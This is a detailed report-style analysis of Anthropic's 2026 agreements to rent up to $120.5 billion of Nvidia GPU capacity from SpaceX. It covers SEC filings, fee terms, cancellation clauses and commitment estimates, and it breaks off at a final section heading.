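# Anthropic's agreements to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing capacity from SpaceX

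## The two companies, the data centres and the filings

Between May and October 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, signed and amended a series of agreements to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company. Under the agreements, which run into 2029, Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after the opening months. The two companies also compete, as SpaceX has its own AI model, Grok.

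### What each company sells

Anthropic sells access to Claude. Individuals and firms pay for subscriptions, programmers use a coding tool called Claude Code, and other companies build Claude into their own products through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Most of the recent growth has come from business customers. Revenue reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period a year earlier (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

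SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, divides its business into three segments. The 2025 figures below come from its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Segment | What it sells | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Rocket launches for companies and governments | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity | Starlink satellite internet and mobile service | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
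| AI | Grok, the social network X, data-centre capacity | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

Starlink earned the profit, and AI took most of the capital. The AI losses in the table are those of xAI and X before SpaceX bought them. Musk started xAI, the developer of Grok, in 2023. xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Because Musk controlled all of these companies, SpaceX treated the mergers as a reorganisation of one owner's holdings and restated its past accounts as if the businesses had already been together.

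The February merger valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk publicly justified the merger by plans for data centres in orbit. He argued that the Earth could not supply AI's electricity without hardship to communities and the environment, but that solar power in space could (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). SpaceX does not expect to begin deploying satellites for this purpose before 2028, but the merger also gave it data centres on the ground.

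### Colossus and Colossus II

Those data centres are Colossus, which some documents call Colossus 1, and Colossus II, both in the Memphis area. xAI built Colossus in the shell of an existing factory and had its first cluster of chips running in 122 days. The first cluster at Colossus II took 91 days. SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a much smaller data centre on a new site. By June 2026 the two together provided about one gigawatt of computing power. The industry measures data centres in units of electrical power because the power supply often limits how many chips a site can run.

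SpaceX had capacity to rent out partly because SpaceXAI, as its AI business is now called, had moved its training to the newer site. Musk wrote on X in May that the move came before he agreed to lease out the older site. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes that post alongside his remark, earlier the same year, that Anthropic's AI was "misanthropic and evil".

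Judging by its accounts, SpaceX may also have wanted the revenue. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI segment took in $818 million and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects. At the rate the two companies first agreed, $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would pay more than four times the segment's first-quarter revenue every quarter to use chips that SpaceX had already bought.

### Why an AI company rents chips

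In the AI industry, "compute" means the capacity to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, processors first used to draw computer graphics. A GPU performs many simple calculations at once, which neural networks also require. Nvidia dominates the GPU market. The older Colossus site has more than 220,000 GPUs from several product generations, according to SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026).

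AI developers need computing capacity for training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running vast amounts of text and other data through it, and is done in large, planned blocks. Inference is answering users' requests, so it grows as customers make more of them. Since 2024 each request has also used more computation, because developers found that models give better answers when they compute more before replying, and software agents that carry out long tasks use even more. A company whose sales are growing fast can therefore run short of chips even if it trains no new models.

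By the spring, Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was rationing it through usage limits. On the day it announced the SpaceX deal, it doubled the amount that paying customers could use Claude Code in any five-hour period, stopped cutting some subscribers' limits at peak hours, and raised the limits on its API.

Renting from SpaceX was a quick way for Anthropic to get more computing capacity. Anthropic expected to have all of the older Colossus site within the month, while capacity under another large agreement, with Google and the chip company Broadcom, would only start to arrive in 2027. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has begun leasing chips in data centres that partners set up for it, through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that compute was Anthropic's biggest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6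 billion, against revenue of $11.6 billion.

### What the companies had to disclose

Almost all public information about the price of the deal comes from documents that the two companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. SpaceX went public in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, the accounts and the risks for investors. A company can submit a draft confidentially, as SpaceX did on 1 April, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and Anthropic did on 1 June, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. SEC staff send comments, the company files amendments, and the sale can go ahead once the SEC declares the statement effective. The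 SEC does not vouch for the contents, and the company is legally answerable for the figures it supplies.

The text of a filing can change considerably between versions. Willison (2026) quotes the passage on Anthropic from SpaceX's first public version, of 20 May, under which either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. By 3 June, SpaceX had added the number of GPUs involved and an initial three-month period during which neither side could give that notice.

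After listing, a company files a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, that gives its results for the past three months and any important change in its risks. SpaceX has filed two, in August and October.

Disclosure law centres on material information, meaning what a reasonable investor would want to know before buying. The Anthropic agreements were plainly material for SpaceX because they were worth $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, and the whole company had taken in $18.7 billion in 2025. Anthropic could hardly leave out a supplier on this scale either, since it told investors that its ability to build and sell models depended on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" and listed a failure to secure enough of it among its risks.

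### Why the two accounts differ

The two companies' filings give different totals and dates, and SpaceX's quarterly reports don't mention Anthropic. Much of this is due to timing. SpaceX last described the agreements by name in its June prospectus, and the companies kept amending them until October. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two sets of documents closely in *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found no SpaceX filing since June that names Anthropic as its tenant. Only Anthropic, therefore, has put the larger October terms on record.

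The figures in the documents also differ because a SpaceX quarterly report records revenue from capacity already supplied, while Anthropic's S-1 gives what the company may pay over the full life of the agreements. A few billion dollars in the first is therefore consistent with $120.5 billion in the second.

US accounting rules require a company to report any customer that supplies at least a tenth of its revenue, but the company doesn't have to name the customer. SpaceX attributes about a third of its third-quarter revenue to a "Customer B". Bloomberg identified this customer as Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The identification fits the numbers well, but neither company's filings say that Customer B is Anthropic.

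SpaceX has not filed the contracts themselves either, so its investors have had to rely on its summaries. On 29 May SEC staff asked the company what thought it had given to filing them. SpaceX replied on 1 June that it had made the agreements in the ordinary course of business and that the rules did not require it to file them.

### Timeline

- **6 May 2026:** Anthropic and SpaceXAI announced that Anthropic would rent all the capacity of the older Colossus site, and gave no price.
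- **20 May:** SpaceX made its S-1 public and with it the first price, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up to the figure in its headline.
- **12 June:** SpaceX issued its final prospectus, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange, as SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) records.
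- **29 September:** Reuters reported from Anthropic's draft S-1 that the ceiling had risen to $84.5 billion, a story that appeared in Chinese the next day as 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).
- **26 October:** Anthropic (2026) announced the public filing of its S-1, in which the ceiling stood at $120.5 billion.
- **2 November:** Anthropic filed the first amendment to its S-1, with third-quarter revenue now stated in dollars.
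- **18 November:** The SEC declared Anthropic's registration effective, and the company priced its shares at $83.
- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, on the schedule it had announced the day before.

Anthropic's share offering was one of the largest ever. The shares were priced above the initial range of $70 to $78, valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, second only to SpaceX's $1.77 trillion in June. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering comprised 980 million shares, of which the company sold about 956 million and existing holders sold the rest. Anthropic raised roughly $79.4 billion before fees. Oreskovic adds that seven strategic partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. The two sums total roughly $105.4 billion, which is less than the $120.5 billion ceiling on the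 SpaceX agreements.

The $120.5 billion figure dates from the October filing, although much of the press coverage of it came in November. The November amendment left the monthly rate and the cancellation dates unchanged, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). 钛媒体 repeated the $120.5 billion ceiling on 10 November in *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026), as did IBTimes UK on 20 November, the day after trading began, in *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). These terms were still the latest published in early December 2026.

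## What the $120.5 billion figure consists of

The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay SpaceX if the agreements ran their full terms and SpaceX delivered all the capacity. Anthropic gave the figure in its S-1, in a passage that Cape Fear Advisors quote. It wrote that it had entered into and amended several agreements with SpaceX.AI LLC, a SpaceX subsidiary, between May and October 2026, with terms extending into 2029. Anthropic expects SpaceX to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026, after which the fees will total about $3.1 billion a month.

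### How a ceiling differs from a price, a purchase, a debt and a forecast

The $120.5 billion ceiling is the monthly fee multiplied by the number of months, plus whatever Anthropic pays during the ramp, the opening months in which SpaceX delivers the capacity in stages. It therefore depends on the length of the agreements as well as the fee. Adding a year at the same fee would raise the ceiling by $37.2 billion without raising the rental price of any chip.

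Anthropic is renting the chips, so SpaceX will still own them when the agreements end. A company that bought $120.5 billion of hardware could keep using it after the last payment, or sell it. Anthropic will have only the benefit of the models it trained and the requests it answered during the agreements.

Anthropic owes SpaceX for capacity month by month, so the $120.5 billion is not a debt for capacity already received. Most of it may never fall due, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. IBTimes UK described the sum as a ceiling that could come down, or disappear, under certain conditions.

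The $120.5 billion figure is based on signed contracts with a stated fee, but Anthropic has not predicted that it will spend the full amount. By contrast, SpaceX forecasts $300 billion to $500 billion of revenue from AI computing once it has ten gigawatts of capacity running, according to 凤凰网, and it has yet to finish building that capacity.

Spending could also exceed the $120.5 billion ceiling, which reflects only the agreements as they stood in October. The two companies can raise it by signing another amendment, as they did repeatedly in the first six months.

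### From $45 billion to $120.5 billion

Three totals for the deal have become public.

| Date | Document | Total | Full monthly rate | End of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2026 | SpaceX's S-1 | $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion (calculated) | $1.25 billion | May 2029 |
| 29 September 2026 | Anthropic's draft S-1, seen by Reuters | Up to $84.5 billion | – | 2029 |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic's S-1 | Up to $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion | 2029 |

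On 6 May the deal covered only Colossus, with more than 300 megawatts of capacity. According to Verdict's *anthropic secures spacex deal*, Anthropic then extended it to Colossus II, an expansion that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, described in a post. SpaceX first disclosed the fee on 20 May, after the expansion. It was $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both sites.

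SpaceX gave no total. The passage from its S-1 that Willison reproduces contains a monthly fee, an end month and a "reduced fee" for May and June 2026, and readers calculated totals from those terms. At $1.25 billion a month, the 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029 come to $43.75 billion. Adding May and June 2026 at the full rate brings that to $46.25 billion. The sum under those terms lies between the two figures, because Anthropic was to pay a reduced fee for May and June. Bloomberg Government put it at "nearly $45 billion". The lower figure of $42.5 billion in 凤凰网 leaves out those two months and corresponds to 34 months of payments, one fewer than there are from July 2026 to May 2029 if May 2029 counts in full.

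An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the figures in SpaceX's filing, according to Techopedia's *Anthropic AI’s Thirst for Processing is Consuming Nearly All SpaceX’s GPU Capacity*. This established the monthly fee and the end month, but it did not mean that Anthropic had promised to pay $45 billion, although Bloomberg Government's headline said the company was "to pay" that sum and Techopedia wrote that it was "committing" it.

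The $84.5 billion figure was the first total to come from one of the companies. Reuters found it in Anthropic's draft S-1, and Chinese outlets repeated its report. 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*, noted that this was almost twice the May figure and that most of the terms still allowed cancellation on 90 days' notice. Neither 龙 nor 凤凰网 gives a new monthly rate.

The monthly rate must have risen, however. At $1.25 billion a month, even an agreement that ran from May 2026 to the end of December 2029 would cost only $55 billion. Spread over those 44 months, $84.5 billion averages $1.92 billion a month, and over the 37 months to May 2029 it averages $2.28 billion. The full monthly rate in the September draft was presumably higher than either average, because Anthropic paid less in the first months.

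The date and content of the amendment behind this increase are not public. SpaceX's final prospectus still listed the $1.25 billion rate on 12 June, so the change came later. US companies file current reports on Form 8-K to tell investors about important events between quarterly reports. Cape Fear Advisors counted ten from SpaceX between the prospectus and the end of October. Only one reported a material new agreement, which concerned its merger with Cursor, a maker of AI coding software. This is consistent with SpaceX's position that it rents out computing capacity in the ordinary course of business, since companies don't have to report ordinary-course contracts on Form 8-K.

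The reported figure rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion in under four weeks, but the agreements behind the $36 billion increase may have been made over a longer period. A draft reflects the agreements in force when the company prepared it, and the version that Reuters saw could have been several weeks old. Anthropic's wording indicates that at least one new agreement or amendment was made in October, but the company did not give its exact date or its share of the increase.

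Even the October figure was preliminary. Anthropic warned on the cover of the S-1 that the information was incomplete and might change, and some of its other totals soon did. Its commitment to Google's cloud business was $111 billion in the draft that Parekh described on 21 October. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was $114.5 billion in the S-1 five days later and $121.3 billion in the amendment of 2 November. The ceiling for SpaceX has held steady by comparison, and the Chinese financial news service 财联社 and IBTimes UK were still reporting $120.5 billion later in November.

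The figure could rise again, because Musk has said that Anthropic may seek another ten gigawatts from SpaceX, as IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) reported on 23 November. That would be about ten times what Colossus and Colossus II together provided in June. This is Musk's account, four weeks after Anthropic filed its S-1, of what a customer might want, and the $120.5 billion does not cover any of this extra capacity.

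### The growth of the monthly rate

Between June and October, the full monthly rate rose from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion, 2.48 times as much. At the full rate, a year would cost $37.2 billion, up from $15 billion. Three months at the new rate would cost Anthropic $9.3 billion, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion it spent on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors take the $9.9 billion figure from the November amendment.

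Anthropic pays a single fee for everything it rents, so it is impossible to tell from the fee's growth alone whether SpaceX is supplying more chips, supplying newer ones or charging more for each.

Anthropic was not yet paying $3.1 billion a month when it filed the S-1, and it has not published the fees for the ramp. SpaceX reported taking in about $5.03 billion from an unnamed "Customer B" in the third quarter, or an average of $1.68 billion a month. If Customer B is Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, Anthropic was paying more than the June rate and a little over half the October rate, which is consistent with being partway through the ramp.

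The $120.5 billion total is between 2.6 and 2.75 times the May total, while the monthly rate has grown to only 2.48 times its earlier level. If the companies had changed only the rate, the total should have grown by less than the rate did, because Anthropic had already paid lower fees for several months. The most likely explanation for the difference is longer terms.

### When the terms end

SpaceX said in May and June that the agreements ran through May 2029. In October, Anthropic described them as "extending into 2029", without giving a month. The published figures can be used to check whether a May end date still fits. Cape Fear Advisors first set out the calculation below in October, and neither company has confirmed the result.

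The 30 months from December 2026, when Anthropic expects full delivery, through May 2029 cost $93 billion at $3.1 billion a month. The fees for the seven months from May to November 2026 are uncertain. They would total $8.75 billion at the June rate of $1.25 billion a month. At $3.1 billion a month they would total $21.7 billion, but Anthropic did not pay that much from the first month. The total by the end of May 2029 is therefore between $101.75 billion and $114.7 billion, which is $5.8 billion to $18.75 billion below the $120.5 billion ceiling.

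If Customer B is Anthropic, SpaceX's revenue from that customer, $5.03 billion for July to September, can narrow the range. The reduced fee for May and June could total anything from zero to $2.5 billion. For October and November, a reasonable lower limit is the July-to-September average of $1.68 billion a month, and the upper limit is the full rate. The total for the seven months is then between $8.4 billion and $13.7 billion. This range is rough, because the revenue SpaceX records in a quarter may differ from what the customer pays in that quarter.

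| Assumption about May to November 2026 | Cost of those months | Total to the end of May 2029 | Shortfall from $120.5 billion | When payments would reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.1 billion in every month | $21.7 billion | $114.7 billion | $5.8 billion | Late July 2029 |
| $1.25 billion in every month | $8.75 billion | $101.75 billion | $18.75 billion | Early December 2029 |
| Estimate from Customer B's payments | $8.4 billion to $13.7 billion | $101.4 billion to $106.7 billion | $13.8 billion to $19.1 billion | Mid-October to early December 2029 |

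The last column assumes that Anthropic goes on paying $3.1 billion a month after May 2029 until it has spent the whole $120.5 billion.

Rounding can't explain the shortfall. Even if "about $3.1 billion" a month was rounded down from nearly $3.15 billion, 37 months would total only about $116.6 billion. To reach the $120.5 billion ceiling by the end of May 2029, Anthropic would have had to pay an average of $3.26 billion a month from the start, including the months when SpaceX had delivered only part of the capacity.

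Either the terms now run beyond May 2029, or "up to" includes money that the stated monthly fee does not account for. Cape Fear Advisors conclude that Anthropic's wording permits both readings. A later end seems more likely. Anthropic described the $120.5 billion as "consisting of" the monthly fee, after a ramp, which leaves little room for a large extra item such as optional capacity. SpaceX describes its cloud contracts as typically lasting three years, and a three-year agreement signed between July and October 2026 would end between July and October 2029, which also fits the phrase "into 2029". Even if Anthropic had paid nothing in May and June 2026 and only $1.25 billion a month from July to November, it would still reach the ceiling before the end of December 2029.

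The agreements may also end in different months. Anthropic gave two dates for the end of the non-cancellable periods, January and March 2027, so at least two agreements are in force, and the companies may have extended only one.

If all the agreements still end in May 2029, the most Anthropic could pay at the stated rate is 5 to 16 per cent less than the $120.5 billion headline figure.

Cape Fear Advisors expected the S-1's table of obligations by year, which Anthropic had left blank in October, to show the month in which the SpaceX agreements end. The figures it cites from the November amendment are $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. Twelve months of SpaceX capacity at the full rate would cost $37.2 billion, more than the entire figure for 2027, so these figures cannot include the SpaceX agreements at their full value and cannot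 be used to work out when the agreements end.

Anthropic revised the registration statement again before the sale. The third amendment, *S-1/A-3*, is dated 17 November and still had the standard warning that its contents might change. By 19 November the company had issued a final prospectus, which was the source for the proceeds reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $81.34 Billion Offering Price Trails SpaceX’s Gross Proceeds* (2026). A day later, IBTimes UK still gave only the year, 2029, for the end of the agreements.

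## How much of the money is committed

Counting from 1 December 2026, Anthropic must pay SpaceX between about $12.4 billion and $21.7 billion before it can leave the agreements, or 10 to 18 per cent of the $120.5 billion maximum. This assumes that neither company can give notice until the initial non-cancellable periods have ended. The range is wide because Anthropic has not published the exact dates or how its spending is split between the agreements.

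### Take-or-pay contracts, break clauses and options

A take-or-pay contract obliges the customer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. A lease with a break clause lets one or both sides end it early by giving notice. Otherwise, it runs for its stated term and the rent remains due. An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at an agreed price. The seller must honour that price and usually charges for the option.

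During the periods when neither side can cancel, Anthropic's agreements work much like take-or-pay contracts. Anthropic pays a monthly fee for access to the chips, so it owes the money even if some of them sit unused.

From early 2027, either company can cancel the agreements on 90 days' written notice, and Anthropic pays for those 90 days. From then on, its firm commitment at any time is about three months' fees, or $9.3 billion at the full monthly rate.

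The agreements also resemble an option, since Anthropic can keep the chips at the agreed fee into 2029 or end the agreements early. That right would be most valuable if rents rose, but SpaceX would then have the most reason to cancel, so Anthropic is protected against a higher price for only 90 days.

### The June and October terms

SpaceX signed its first agreement with Anthropic on 3 May 2026, three days before the public announcement. According to the final prospectus of 12 June, either side could cancel with 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period". Anthropic's October S-1 has the same notice period but puts the end of the non-cancellable periods in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors quote both versions.

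| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancellable period | First three months | Until January 2027 under one agreement, March 2027 under another |
| Notice after that | 90 days, by either side | 90 days in writing, by either side |
| Earliest exit, if notice has to wait for the period to end | About 1 November 2026 | 1 April to 1 May 2027 under one agreement, 30 May to 29 June 2027 under the other |
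| Full monthly rate | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |

The June exit date is correct if the three months ran from 3 May. The October dates are ranges because Anthropic gave only the months.

Under the June terms, either company could have left the deal before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Under the October terms, Anthropic has to keep paying through the winter and SpaceX has to keep supplying the chips.

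Anthropic has not published the start dates of the new non-cancellable periods. If the period ending in January applies to the 3 May agreement, that period has grown from three months to eight or nine. For an agreement signed in October, a non-cancellable period ending in March would last four to six months.

### Musk's "180-day lease"

The length of the deal was in dispute before SpaceX went public. On 28 May, eight days after SpaceX published its S-1, Musk wrote on X that the company had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years". He called the agreement "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the capacity back if compute became very scarce. He also promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp", which does not appear in the published terms.

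How long Anthropic was committed to paying mattered to anyone valuing SpaceX's shares. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* compared the $45 billion that Anthropic would pay over three years with at most $7.5 billion over six months.

*How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026) argued that Musk had directly contradicted SpaceX's S-1, where the company wrote that Anthropic "has agreed to pay a monthly fee through May 2029". SpaceX had repeated this in several places, so it was unlikely to be a mistake. *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic* (2026) argued instead that Musk had only stated more strongly a caveat already in the document.

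The two accounts of whether SpaceX had committed itself for years are compatible. The S-1 gave both the agreements' end date of May 2029 and the 90-day exit in the same passage. Anthropic had therefore agreed to pay until May 2029 only if nobody cancelled the agreements first.

The accounts differ on the opening months. The S-1 passage that Willison quotes has no initial period, so as worded, it let either side give notice immediately and leave after 90 days. Musk described a longer commitment of 180 days. If he was right, the S-1 understated how firmly the two companies were bound at the start.

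SpaceX added the three-month period in an amended prospectus on 1 June (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk probably counted the notice as part of the 180-day lease. Read literally, his "thereafter" would add the 90 days to the 180, making the minimum about nine months, which does not fit the prospectus.

Musk's description also differed from the prospectus on what would happen if neither company acted. In a post on 1 June that Malik quotes, Musk wrote that the companies might let the deal end or renew it, and that the price could rise, fall or stay the same. A 180-day lease expires unless both sides renew it. Under the prospectus, the agreements would continue at the same fee until May 2029 unless one side gave notice. Investors could therefore expect the revenue to continue by default, although either company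 could threaten to cancel if the other refused to renegotiate the price.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October, shortly before the 180 days ended. The two companies had already replaced the June terms with a larger deal that had later exit dates.

### When notice can start, and what "reduced" means

Under the October terms, either side may cancel each agreement on 90 days' notice "following" its non-cancellable period. That could mean that Anthropic can give notice only after the period ends, and must then pay for another 90 days. It could also mean that Anthropic can give notice during the period and leave as soon as it ends.

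Cape Fear Advisors assumes that notice can be given only after the three months are over. Musk's figure of 180 days supports this assumption, because the June terms had almost the same wording and add up to 180 days only if the notice period follows the three months. This evidence is indirect, however, because SpaceX wrote the June summary and Anthropic wrote the October one, and the unpublished contracts may be more precise than either.

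Cancelling seems to cost nothing beyond the fees for the notice period. When SpaceX explained to the SEC in June why it had not filed the contracts, it said that either party could cancel "without adverse contractual consequences". That statement was about the June terms, and the published October wording neither sets nor rules out a cancellation fee.

IBTimes UK wrote that the sum could be "reduced" as well as cancelled, but the sentence on cancellation in Anthropic's S-1 gives no separate right to reduce an agreement. Anthropic would still pay less if it cancelled only one of the two agreements, if the companies negotiated a smaller deal, or if SpaceX delivered late.

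Anthropic may already be giving some capacity back. In late November the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis told clients that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, an older Nvidia chip, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants at about $5 an hour each. At that price, they would bring in about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of the full monthly rate on Anthropic's agreements.

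SpaceX was offering the H200s for delivery in early 2027, but if Anthropic had to wait until the non-cancellable period ended to give notice, it could not return any chips under the two agreements before April. The H200s may come under an agreement with its own end date, the companies may have agreed on an early return, or Anthropic may have been able to give notice before the period ended.

### The firm minimum

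The table below shows what Anthropic must pay from 1 December 2026 until the earliest date it can exit, at $3.1 billion a month. Each row treats all the spending as if it fell under a single agreement whose non-cancellable period ended on the date shown.

| Non-cancellable period ends | Earliest exit if notice has to wait | Cost from 1 December | Share of the $120.5 billion | Cost if notice can expire as the period ends |
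|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 1 April | $12.4 billion | 10% | $3.1 billion |
| 31 January 2027 | 1 May | $15.5 billion | 13% | $6.2 billion |
| 1 March 2027 | 30 May | $18.6 billion | 15% | $9.3 billion |
| 31 March 2027 | 29 June | $21.7 billion | 18% | $12.4 billion |

The true minimum lies between the extremes, because at least two agreements cover the spending. If two agreements each covered half, and both periods ended on the last day of the month, Anthropic would have to pay $18.6 billion.

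Early notice would save three months' fees, or $9.3 billion. The two lowest figures in the last column apply only if a company gave notice in the autumn, because leaving on 1 January required notice by 3 October and leaving on 31 January required it by 2 November. A company that first gave notice on 1 December could leave on 1 March at the earliest, so the realistic minimum with early notice is $9.3 billion to $12.4 billion, or 8 to 10 per cent of the ceiling.

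These figures all assume that Anthropic pays the full rate for all of December. Each would be $1.4 billion lower if SpaceX finished delivery only at the end of the month and Anthropic paid $1.68 billion for December, equal to the average monthly revenue from "Customer B" in the third quarter.

The $120.5 billion also includes what Anthropic paid before December, an estimated $8.4 billion to $13.7 billion. If the companies have to wait before giving notice, these payments and the firm minimum total $20.8 billion to $35.4 billion, or 17 to 29 per cent of the maximum. Anthropic owes the other $85 billion to $100 billion only if neither company cancels.

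Under the June terms, Anthropic would have had to pay at most $7.5 billion between signing and the earliest exit, about a sixth of the total at the time. The October terms commit it to roughly three to five times as much money, but a similar or somewhat larger share of the new total.

The commitments that Anthropic reports as conditional or terminable cannot include all the SpaceX spending it is free to cancel. The November amendment to its S-1 put its commitments of every kind at about $895.4 billion, of which $213.8 billion depended on conditions or could be terminated, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Only about $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027. Cancelling the SpaceX agreements would save Anthropic $9.3 billion in fees by that date, even if it could not leave until the end of June.

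### Whether the agreements will outlast their exit dates

How much Anthropic pays beyond the minimum will depend largely on the price and availability of other computing capacity in spring 2027.

Anthropic has a clear financial reason to leave the agreements. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It blamed its $567 million quarterly operating loss mainly on this compute and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. It plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. Cape Fear Advisors therefore assumes that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX capacity first, although Anthropic has not named the supplier of its short-term compute.

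Rents also began to fall in late November. SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwells, a newer Nvidia chip than the H200, by 20 to 35 per cent, and was offering the returned H200s at about 23 per cent below that week's market price. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) relies on the same SemiAnalysis report, so it is not independent confirmation.

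The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* offers better corroboration, describing a "sudden overhang of supply". The same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers they no longer needed. Shaw (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* that SemiAnalysis expects the pressure on prices to grow in 2027 as more chips, including Google's own, arrive. Parekh adds that US curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad could free more capacity for American developers.

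The price cuts are weak evidence that Anthropic will leave. SpaceX lowered the Blackwell price for small customers to roughly what large ones such as Anthropic and Google already paid, so Anthropic did not gain a cheaper alternative. The chips that Anthropic is reportedly giving up are also an older type.

On 8 November the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to demand a much higher price, and Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), he assumed that newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax breaks and slow construction. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had campaigned to pause approvals of new data centres.

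A pause of that kind would probably come too late to decide what happens in 2027. Musk has said that SpaceX's competitors usually need two and a half years to open a data centre. By that estimate, most sites blocked in 2027 would not have opened until the second half of 2029, when the SpaceX agreements will be ending.

Anthropic's growth is a stronger reason to expect it to stay. Its revenue rose by 47 per cent between the second and third quarters, and it may not have enough replacement capacity when the exit dates arrive. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional or terminable commitments falls due after September 2027, and some of that capacity depends on partners raising money to build it. In October Musk, whose company competes with those that build AI data centres, wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no other substantial revenue. If he is right, Anthropic's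 replacement capacity may arrive late, in which case it would need SpaceX's chips for longer.

SpaceX has less reason to take the chips back than Musk suggested in May. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX has since sidelined some of its own AI projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine, while renting capacity to both companies. Musk also says that Google wants more. Kowalski (2026) notes in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, so its interest doesn't guarantee lasting demand.

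Even if Anthropic stays, it may not pay $120.5 billion. Either company could give notice and try to renegotiate the price, with SpaceX asking for more in a shortage or Anthropic asking for a discount in a glut. Musk wrote, in reply to a clip shared by an AI commentator, that the arrangement worked both ways and that SpaceX's revenue would fall if compute became plentiful and cheap.

Anthropic will pay the full amount only if the October fee stays close enough to the market price that neither company wants to renegotiate it for more than two years. That seems unlikely, given how often they changed the terms in the first six months. Anthropic will more probably keep most of the newer chips beyond the spring of 2027, but at a different price or in different quantities.

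## What capacity is rented and what each chip costs

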